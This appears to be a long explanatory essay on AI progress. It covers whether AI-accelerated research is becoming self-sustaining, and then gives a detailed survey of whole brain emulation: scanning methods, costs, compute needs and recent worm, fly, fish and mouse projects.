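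The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a backlog of human research explains the drop in loss. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of human discoveries together and trained on a larger scale, loss would have dropped steeply without any help from AI. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

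Bigger training runs and better training data could also have contributed. A plot of loss against release date doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

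The curve might also be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the flat stretch would look flatter than it was. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Even a real sevenfold acceleration in loss would not mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index, and on a similar index that METR uses, show no matching acceleration, which is a good reason not to treat loss as a measure of overall progress. METR researchers suggested in a December 5 note that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

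Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compares models that anyone can download to estimate how much loss leaves out. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. A company's progress could therefore speed up a great deal with no change in its loss curve.

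Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The curve makes this more credible because it shows that pretraining was improving quickly again by 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

### Does each round strengthen the next?

AI is already helping to produce better AI, so a feedback loop exists. An intelligence explosion would also require that loop to be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without a growing supply of chips and people. A laboratory that doubled its speed and then stayed at that speed would have made a valuable one-time gain, but it would not have started an intelligence explosion.

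Tom Davidson, whose work with Eth estimated the returns to research, breaks the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he judges the first stage much stronger than he had thought, because a fairly modest rise in test scores seems to have brought a lot of extra labor. He also raises his estimate of the last stage a little, since some of the acceleration may be due to progress being easier to make than he expected.

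The middle stage is the weak point. METR's result is evidence against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, that extra researchers are almost useless unless computing power grows faster too. But because Anthropic's computing power was still growing, the result can't rule out the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but the published report leaves out its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way."

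The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is more confident. When it shortened its forecasts on November 10, it relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Earlier in 2026, it had begun to favor a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The group subtracts 1 from that speed-up, estimates how long the remainder takes to double, and extends the trend. A speed-up of 1.25 would become 1.5, then 2, then 3, at equal intervals. The method is easy to check against new data, but it assumes that the speed-up keeps compounding, which is disputed.

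Estimates of the speed-up rose during 2026. In April, Anthropic put it "well short" of a doubling. By late September the company's estimate was a factor of at least 1.5, and METR's in November was about 1.9. The rise is consistent with a strengthening feedback loop, but the estimates relied on different methods, and better measurement may explain some of the increase.

Under Cunningham and colleagues' tougher test, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. According to dprkay, METR's trend for Anthropic is now about 29 points a year. If a point on Anthropic's version of the index represents about as much progress as a point on Epoch's, a year of gains would have to make research almost 60 times as productive to meet that threshold. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents is a 2.5-fold gain and Anthropic's engineers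 reported a fourfold one, both far too small.

By that standard, the loop was not self-sustaining in late 2026, and much of the progress still came from adding chips. It could become self-sustaining later if each point brings a larger gain. A direct test would hold a laboratory's computing power constant and check whether its progress kept accelerating, but the leading companies are buying chips as fast as they can.

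## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom divides brain emulation into three stages. First, machines scan the brain finely enough to capture every part that matters. Software then turns the images into a model by tracing each neuron, finding its synapses and estimating their strength. Finally, a computer simulates the model together with a body and an environment, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days.

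Like Chalmers's argument for brute-force copying, the roadmap assumes that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would still need a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

The model must also work while leaving out everything below some level of detail, as software that emulates an old computer leaves out the currents in its chips. This would not work for turbulent water, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the same is true of brains, emulation is probably infeasible.

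They list eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum states. Coarse models need less computing but more understanding, because someone must know what a region computes before replacing its neurons with a formula. Their rough estimates for running a human brain in real time include these:

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
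| Single neurons and their firing | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and ion channels inside each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| The position of every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected the necessary level of detail to fall between the second and fourth rows. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would have to track how proteins join together. The majority's range alone covers a ten-million-fold difference in the computing power needed.

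*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work differently, into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model from both. In 2008 the hope was that a scan of dead tissue would supply nearly everything, though Sandberg and Bostrom warned that nobody knew how much of a neuron's function could be worked out from its appearance. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) explains that recordings matter because even a simple digital neuron has at least a hundred adjustable numbers, such as how quickly it recovers after firing, and modelers set them by comparing the digital neuron with real ones.

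Sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, a rate some 860,000 times lower. They also reach only shallow tissue, while electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for now, and that researchers will have to infer activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue. This raises again the question Sandberg and Bostrom left open. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of any particular person.

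### Slicing the brain, or swelling it

The human brain packs about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses into some 1.2 liters. Its thinnest fibers are 50 nanometers across or less, and tracing them through dense tissue requires a resolution of roughly 15 nanometers. Functional MRI, which doctors and psychologists use on living people, is more than 6,000 times too coarse even at its finest resolution.

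Mapping projects usually divide images of tissue into cubes 10 nanometers on a side. A human brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21 of these cubes, so storing one byte for each would take more than a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. The useful information is the wiring diagram, which at about 100 bits per synapse would fill some two petabytes (2,000 terabytes), roughly half a million times less than the images.

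Electron microscopy, which forms images with electrons instead of light, easily resolves such detail. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that lock its molecules in place, then stain it with heavy metals and embed it in resin. A diamond knife shaves off slices about 30 nanometers thick, a microscope photographs each one, and software stacks the photographs into a three-dimensional image. A brain 15 centimeters long would yield five million slices. In practice, the technicians would have to cut it into smaller blocks first and match up the fibers across every cut.

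In 2008 a good electron microscope recorded about a million points a second. Machines with many parallel beams now record 100 to 200 million. At 150 million a second, a single machine would need about 250,000 years to image a human brain. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, calculated in 2023 that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 machine-years. A human brain is some 2,700 times as large, so at the same rate it would take about 270,000 machine-years, which is close to the first estimate.

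Prices for these machines range from half a million to ten million dollars. If each lasted five years, mapping a human brain would use up about 50,000 of them. At an average of $2 million apiece, they would cost $100 billion. Schons also estimates about $100 billion for a first human wiring diagram, by scaling up the expected cost of a mouse's and assuming that software does nearly all the checking.

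Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue because light microscopes can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometers. Researchers fix the tissue, form a gel throughout it, loosen the tissue's own structure and add water. The gel swells like the filling of a diaper and pulls the molecules apart. If it swells sixteenfold in every direction, two points 15 nanometers apart end up 240 nanometers apart, which an ordinary microscope can separate. At that expansion, a whole human brain would swell to about five cubic meters.

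With one leading version of this method, a standard light microscope takes 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of the original tissue. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 years, longer than with electron microscopy. But a faster type of light microscope, designed for larger features, records 56 times as many points a second. If engineers could combine it with the finer tissue preparation, the total would drop to about 16,000 machine-years, so about 16,000 microscopes could finish in one year. At up to $250,000 each, they would cost at most $4 billion, plus the wages of one or two thousand laboratory workers. Unlike the $100 billion estimate, which is for machines that already exist, this one depends on a combination that nobody has yet achieved.

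In expanded tissue, researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins, four to six at a time and up to about 20 over several rounds. Electron microscopes show shapes in gray and reveal little about chemistry. For example, some synapses are silent because they lack a particular receptor. Sandberg and Bostrom report that silent synapses look the same as active ones, so a model built from shape alone would treat the two alike.

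Each round of labeling requires imaging the brain again, so four rounds would increase the imaging time from 16,000 machine-years to 64,000. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. At five per round, 200 labels would take 40 rounds and 640,000 machine-years, assuming the tissue survived that long.

Both methods destroy the brain. The chemicals that preserve its structure kill its cells, and slicing or swelling the tissue completes the destruction. No gentler method comes close to the necessary resolution. Light scatters within about a millimeter of the surface of living tissue, and X-rays intense enough to show 50-nanometer details kill cells. Robert Freitas, who took part in the Oxford workshop, suggested that tiny devices might one day take measurements from inside a living brain, but nobody has built them.

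Scanning would also lose some of the brain's contents. A thought that exists only as a pattern of current activity leaves no structure for a microscope to detect, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to have no memory of the time just before the scan. They doubt that much more would be lost, because people have recovered after nearly drowning in water so cold that their brain activity temporarily stopped.

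The spinal cord weighs only about 2.5% as much as the brain, but it holds some learned control of movement. An emulation with a generic replacement might spend months relearning how to use a body. Researchers would want to find problems like this by emulating animals first, since nobody can scan the same person twice.

### From images to a wiring diagram

Software then has to follow every neuron through the images. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one. A wrong merger can give a neuron thousands of connections that belong to its neighbor, so people check the results. In one cubic millimeter of human cortex, the brain's outer layer, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

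Schons describes two ways to reduce this. Google's PATHFINDER software is trained to recognize realistic neuron shapes and rejects implausible mergers, which cuts human checking about 80-fold. The same reduction here would still leave almost four billion hours of checking. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Each cell carries its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinct color under the microscope. But cells have to make these proteins while alive, which is much easier to arrange in a mouse than in a person.

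Checking a rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the total cost would have to be about one cent per neuron. Schons says many experts nonetheless think automation will soon solve the checking problem. Slicing, staining and imaging would then take up most of the time and money, and better software speeds up those steps much less.

### Fast signals and slow changes

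A wiring diagram shows where signals can go, but not what each neuron does when a signal arrives or how the connection changes afterwards.

Researchers understand fairly well how neurons behave over milliseconds. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a nerve cell fires. Sandberg and Bostrom note that working out a single impulse took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. Researchers have spent decades testing equations of this kind against real neurons, but they still disagree about how much of a neuron's shape matters, because its branches can process signals on their own. Modeling those branches can take 100 times as much computing as treating the neuron as a single point.

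The brain also changes as it works. A busy synapse may become less or more responsive within a fraction of a second. Over minutes and hours, synapses strengthen or weaken in lasting ways, and over days and weeks some disappear and new ones form. Learning and memory depend on the plasticity rules, which describe how activity changes the connections between neurons. About 200 kinds of molecule are involved in changing synapses, and the longest-lasting changes also require neurons to switch genes on or off.

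The rules by which experience changes synapses are hard to observe. To learn how an experience changed a synapse, a researcher would need to see it in fine detail before and after, but microscopes that can show this detail destroy the tissue. Researchers can instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at different moments and compare the results. These neurons take one to three months to mature, and nobody knows whether they change in the same way as neurons in a working brain.

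Each such measurement costs perhaps $30 to $100. A million would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheaper version of the brain scan. No one knows how many would be enough.

Without plasticity rules, every lasting connection in an emulation would stay at the strength it had in the scan. The emulation could still react to things. If you told it a phone number, it might hold the number for a few seconds as a pattern of activity. Once that activity faded, the number would be gone, because hearing it hadn't changed any connections. The emulation might seem normal for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn a skill or remember what had happened to it the day before.

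Definitions of emulation differ on whether it must include long-term learning. The minimal definition from Zanichelli and colleagues requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, varied cell types and realistic timing, but not long-term learning. Schons thinks any viable emulation must include changes in wiring, and Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" level requires a full human capacity to learn. A model could therefore meet the minimal definition and still be useless for any job that takes longer than a few minutes.

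Slightly wrong rules might do more harm than missing ones, because their errors can compound. Suppose a faulty rule strengthened some synapses by an extra 1% each day, and nothing corrected it. After a week they would be about 7% too strong, which a test might miss. After a year they would be about 38 times as strong as they should be. Real brains have mechanisms that pull runaway activity back toward normal, but modelers would have to get the rules for those right too.

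Drugs give some idea of how an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and sedatives such as Valium make it harder to form new memories. Both act on brain chemistry and leave most of the wiring unchanged. By contrast, some people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can still think and speak. The emulation might therefore be coherent and recognizable but have different moods, learn differently and gradually change in personality. It might also drift into a state that no living brain could enter. The comparison is loose because drugs affect moment-to-moment signaling as well as plasticity, but it is a good reason not to judge an emulation by its first conversation.

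The problem may be simpler than modeling 200 separate molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that many of them could be backups for a few basic functions, which simpler rules might reproduce. People's brains also probably differ mostly in their wiring. If so, researchers could work out the rules once and adjust them slightly for each new brain.

### Why memory decides the size of the computer

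Consider a fairly detailed model that divides each neuron into five sections and includes the brief changes in synapses but not the lasting ones. It advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so it has to complete 10,000 steps a second to keep up with a living brain. Each synapse takes about eight arithmetic operations per step:

170 trillion synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 steps = 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

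The neurons add only about 2%. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar figure, about 10^19, and one to three petabytes of memory.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. It is much faster at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is what AI models require, but the brain's scattered connections don't fit that pattern. The arithmetic for an emulation would therefore take about 200,000 chips. Moving the data would take about nine million if the chips fetched 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second.

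Almost all of this work is unnecessary. The average neuron fires only about once a second, so in nearly every step no signal reaches a given synapse. While the synapse is quiet, its state fades along a known curve. A program can leave it alone until the next signal arrives and then calculate how far it has faded. This takes about 100 operations per signal, compared with 80,000 a second before. Most of the remaining arithmetic is for the neurons, and about 5,000 chips could handle it, even with an allowance for plasticity and for delays inside the machine.

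But the computer still has to store the quiet synapses. At 16 bytes each, they take up 2.7 petabytes. Plasticity roughly doubles this, because the program must keep a record of each synapse's recent activity. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to around 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

3,500,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = about 44,000 chips

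If modelers could delete the weakest synapses without changing how the emulation behaved, the total might fall to two petabytes or even one, which would take about 25,000 or 12,500 chips. Running one emulation in real time would therefore need the computing power of roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The low end is the least certain, because nobody has tried deleting most of the synapses in a detailed model of a whole brain.

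Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 chips for a human brain, but that assumes the simplest possible neurons, so the agreement is partly luck. Nvidia's later H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, 141 gigabytes, so about 25,000 of them could hold what takes 44,000 H100s. Some people at the Oxford workshop thought an emulation might have to track proteins throughout every neuron, which would take far more chips than any of these figures.

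### How fast could an emulation think?

After each step, the chips have to exchange signals before starting the next, because a neuron on one chip may connect to thousands on others. They have 100 microseconds per step when the emulation runs in real time, 20 at five times that speed, and 10 at ten times.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds to update them. Running at ten times real time would allow only about 10 microseconds per update, which is too short even if signals took no time to travel. Running at five times real time would leave about nine microseconds to exchange signals and update the synapses that receive them, so the limit for a machine of this size is probably near five times real time.

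An owner with more money could run the emulation faster by spreading its neurons over more chips. Special hardware could also help, as could a coarser model with longer time steps, if one turned out to be accurate enough. But sending a message between chips and getting a reply takes about a microsecond, which is all the time available for each step at 100 times real time. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards. At that speed, this model would have a tenth of a nanosecond for each step, in which light travels three centimeters.

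Experiments haven't reached even ordinary human speed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, with far fewer synapses than a real brain has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, mainly because the chips spent so long waiting for each other's signals.

### A much lower estimate of the brain's computing power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concluded in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what it takes to update every synapse at every step, and hundreds of times less than the more efficient method needs. A single H100 can reach about that speed on the kind of multiplication it was designed for.

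The estimates differ because they measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which might be very hard to write. An emulation also has to reproduce how the brain performs them. For example, any modern computer can multiply two numbers in a single operation, but a program that emulates the circuits of an old pocket calculator has to update thousands of simulated switches to get the same answer. A programmer who understands multiplication can skip the switches, but nobody understands the brain well enough to take a similar shortcut. Emulation was attractive because it wouldn't require that understanding.

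Carlsmith's figure is therefore a better guide to the computing power needed for AI built on other principles than for the first emulation. Later emulations might come closer to it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first ones to include more detail than necessary, because researchers would need a working emulation to find out what they could leave out. They could then remove one kind of detail at a time and compare the simpler version with the original. For details that affect plasticity, that comparison might have to run for months of the emulation's life, at tens of thousands of dollars an hour.

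## How far has brain emulation got?

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped nearly all the wiring of a few small nervous systems and built models that reproduce some of the animals' behavior. In larger animals they have mapped only fragments, and the models rely more on guesswork. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

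| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Nearly all | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Nearly all | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2%, mostly unchecked | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth, mostly unchecked | Hundreds |

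### Why nobody has emulated the worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimeter long. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with colored pens on printed microscope images. They also had to combine images from five worms.

The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. Most worm neurons seem to send signals that vary smoothly in strength, unlike the all-or-nothing impulses of human neurons, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often didn't flow as expected from the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals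 that act on cells they aren't connected to.

Recording activity across the whole nervous system would help fill these gaps, but the best recordings capture only half the neurons, for a few minutes, in a worm held still. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width each second, and its body bends into shapes that no tracking software can follow. Pooling data from many worms is of limited help, because two worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections.

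Critics of brain emulation often ask how anyone could emulate a human when nobody has emulated a worm. Schons replies that even the smallest animals can be hard to record, sometimes harder than animals with many more neurons. This reasonably explains why work on the worm has lagged behind work on the fly, but it is less reassuring about humans, whose brains are far harder to record than a worm's.

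The most detailed worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024. An earlier project, OpenWorm, had simulated a crawling worm, but its model nervous system sent commands to the body without receiving feedback. In BAAIWorm, simulated neurons drive 96 muscles, the body moves through a virtual fluid, and the movement changes what the sensory neurons detect. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a real one does.

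BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Its makers divided each into tiny segments with 14 kinds of ion channel, the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell. They compared five of the model neurons with recordings from real cells and set the others by analogy. They then adjusted the properties of the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in living worms. The wiring therefore comes from real worms, but the connection strengths were chosen to make the model fit, and other strengths might fit equally well. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behavior, not a complete digital twin of the worm.

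Another approach trains ordinary artificial neural networks to predict a worm's neural activity from its recent past, without modeling the biology. With recordings from 284 worms, such networks can predict roughly the next 15 to 20 seconds. If the current trend held, extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

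### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with 127,400 of the neurons and about 50 million synapses. They made the model neurons as simple as they could.

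Each simulated neuron works like a leaky bucket. Incoming signals raise its voltage, which otherwise drains away, and when the voltage reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. All the neurons have the same threshold and drain at the same rate. The effect of one neuron's signal on another is:

effect = ± W × number of synapses between them

The sign is plus if the first neuron excites the second and minus if it inhibits it. The researchers inferred the sign from the chemical the first neuron probably releases. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only number they had to fit. They made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and chose W so that a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

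The model then agreed with experiments on 91% of 164 predictions. Most were about feeding and grooming the antennae, such as which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to extend its mouthparts. A single adjustable number can't store the answers to 164 questions, so the wiring must contain a lot of information about these behaviors. But scientists already understood both circuits well, and the result is weak evidence that the same method would work for flight or courtship.

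The model also leaves out much of what a living brain does. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas real brains are always active. It has no direct electrical connections between neurons, no hunger or sleepiness, and no way to learn.

### The "uploaded" fly

On March 8, 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean its antennae, then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behavioral accuracy.

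That figure matches the one Shiu and colleagues had reported for their 2024 model, which had no body. Shiu now works on Eon's fly, which uses that model as its brain. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems published a much more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which gives no accuracy figure for the fly with a body.

According to this account, when the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The program runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and moves the body for 15 milliseconds, then repeats the cycle. Two kinds of output neuron control turning, one controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers set by hand how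 strongly each selected neuron affects movement.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. Other researchers had trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon compares the brain model's output neurons to a steering wheel and pedals, from which you can predict a lot about where a car will go without any description of the engine. The simulated fly's eyes are connected to a detailed model of the fly's visual system, but Eon admits that vision is somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon writes that the result does not yet prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior.

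Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". Within about two weeks, researchers at the University of Washington illustrated the objection with a deliberately absurd model, *The digital sphinx*, which put a worm's connectome inside a virtual fly. Trainable networks carried signals into and out of the worm's wiring, and reinforcement learning adjusted those networks until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking. The trained networks had presumably learned to make the fly walk using whatever signals they received.

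Reviewers for the journal *eLife* supported the warning but wanted better evidence. One suggested scrambling the worm's wiring or replacing it with a random network to see whether the fly still walked. Another pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. Such hybrids can also have practical uses in engineering. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) places BAAIWorm's neurons inside the controller of a robot that handles objects. The connections between the neurons are frozen, and only the networks on either side of the worm circuit learn.

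The sphinx shows that lifelike walking, most of what made Eon's video impressive, is no evidence of a lifelike brain. It does not refute the underlying brain model, because nobody trained that model to produce a behavior, and Shiu and colleagues had tested it against real flies. Eon's demonstration therefore adds a body to a good model of two reflex-like behaviors, but it provides little new evidence about how much of a fly the wiring captures. A stronger test would be to scramble the wiring and check whether the virtual fly still found its food. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for the field to agree on such criteria for success before anyone makes another claim of this kind.

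FlyWire's map stopped at the neck, so Eon could not follow signals down to the neurons that move the legs. That gap became easier to fill in September 2026, when Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest complete map of any animal by number of neurons. Researchers can also compare it with a recent map of a female's brain and nerve cord to see how much individual flies differ.

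Within days, people were posting videos of the male fly's "brain" playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code was public and found that most don't run a full loop from the senses to movement through the fly's own wiring. The Beat Saber program had learned a single song and barely used its visual input. As with the sphinx, other programs trained such a flexible network on top of the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered.

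### Activity and wiring from the same fish

To learn how wiring produces activity, researchers would ideally measure both in the same brain. The zebrafish larva suits this because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. Scientists at Harvard, Janelia and Google held a larva's head still, showed it moving patterns and flashes of light, and recorded the activity of more than 70,000 of its neurons for about two hours. They then preserved the brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. A preliminary version of the combined data, called Fish Fire&Wire, was available by September 2026, although people were still checking the wiring.

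With these data, researchers can build a model from a brain's wiring and check whether it produces the activity that brain produced when alive. Nobody could do this for a whole vertebrate brain before. An earlier test on a small part of the brain was encouraging: a model based on the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish larva's brainstem correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

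The recordings are seriously limited because they capture each neuron only about once a second. The fastest neurons in the fish are roughly a hundred times quicker, so a model could match the recordings and still get the timing of individual signals wrong. Networks trained on the activity alone also predict the next moment much better than later ones, and training them on two more fish did not help.

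Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fish larva or an insect within three to eight years if researchers get enough money and data. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organization where one of Schons's co-authors works, gave the same range for zebrafish and flies.

### Why a mouse map has become cheaper

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and nobody has mapped more than a cubic millimeter of a mouse brain. The mapped piece, from the visual cortex, holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before preserving it, researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. By January 2025 they had checked the map for just over 1,700 of the long fibers that carry the neurons' signals.

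The cost of checking also made a map of the whole mouse brain look unaffordable. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging the brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and checking the traced neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd when he read such figures, but he now thinks a complete map could be made in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.40 per neuron, compared with $100 to $300 for checking alone in the older estimate.

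He credits expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's protein barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER software. The software accounts for most of the saving. If it cuts human checking 80-fold, as it has in tests, the cost of checking falls from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million. Adding the old price of imaging brings the total to $290–560 million, so reaching $100 million also requires cheaper imaging and even less checking.

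Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper. If the faster version that engineers hope to build works, one light microscope could image a mouse brain in about six years. Barcodes could reduce the checking further. In a test on mouse tissue, they made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single color. But the test covered a hundredth of a cubic millimeter, about 1/45,000 of a whole mouse brain.

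The $100 million figure is therefore a forecast that depends on several methods working together at a scale nobody has tried. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" and only later ones would cost tens of millions, which fits the arithmetic better. Even the higher figure is far below the 2023 estimate. He expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse to cost about $1 billion, since a map is only part of what an emulation needs.

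Existing models of the mouse brain cover single regions or use wiring estimated from statistics. The Allen Institute has modeled 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, about 52,000 of them in detail, and their responses to moving stripes resemble those of real neurons. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex. It had no wiring map, so its software grew virtual neurons from known shapes and connected them where their branches came close together. The virtual tissue's activity looked realistic, but critics noted that many different settings can produce the same activity, so a match doesn't show that the model works the way real tissue does.

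The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That would require mapping all of the mouse brain's wiring by early 2028, up from 0.2% now, and then finding the strengths of the connections, and nothing Eon has published makes this look likely.

### Human-scale simulations

The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is also about a cubic millimeter in size, and surgeons removed it from a patient with epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers had fully checked 104 when they released the map. Simulations, however, have already reached the size of a human brain, because a computer can simulate billions of neurons whether or not their wiring is correct.

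*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, published in a journal in 2024) describes the best-known simulation, Fudan University's model of 86 billion simplified neurons. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, while estimates for a real brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Schons estimates that each simulated neuron had roughly five to ten times fewer synapses than a real one. The simulation slowed down when the neurons fired more often, because the chips had to exchange more signals. It ran at 1/65 of real time when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, and at about 1/119 when they fired 30 times. At the slower speed, the five minutes of brain time that the researchers simulated would take about ten hours.

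Its wiring, not its speed, disqualifies it as an emulation, since a slow copy of a brain would still be a copy. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same platform, explains that the structure came from MRI and PET scans. These divided the brain into cubes three millimeters on a side, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. The scans indicate roughly how strongly one cube connects to another, but they can't show which neurons inside the cubes connect, so the program filled in those connections. Whatever the scanned person had learned, such as a language or a friend's face, would depend largely on the connections the program made up.

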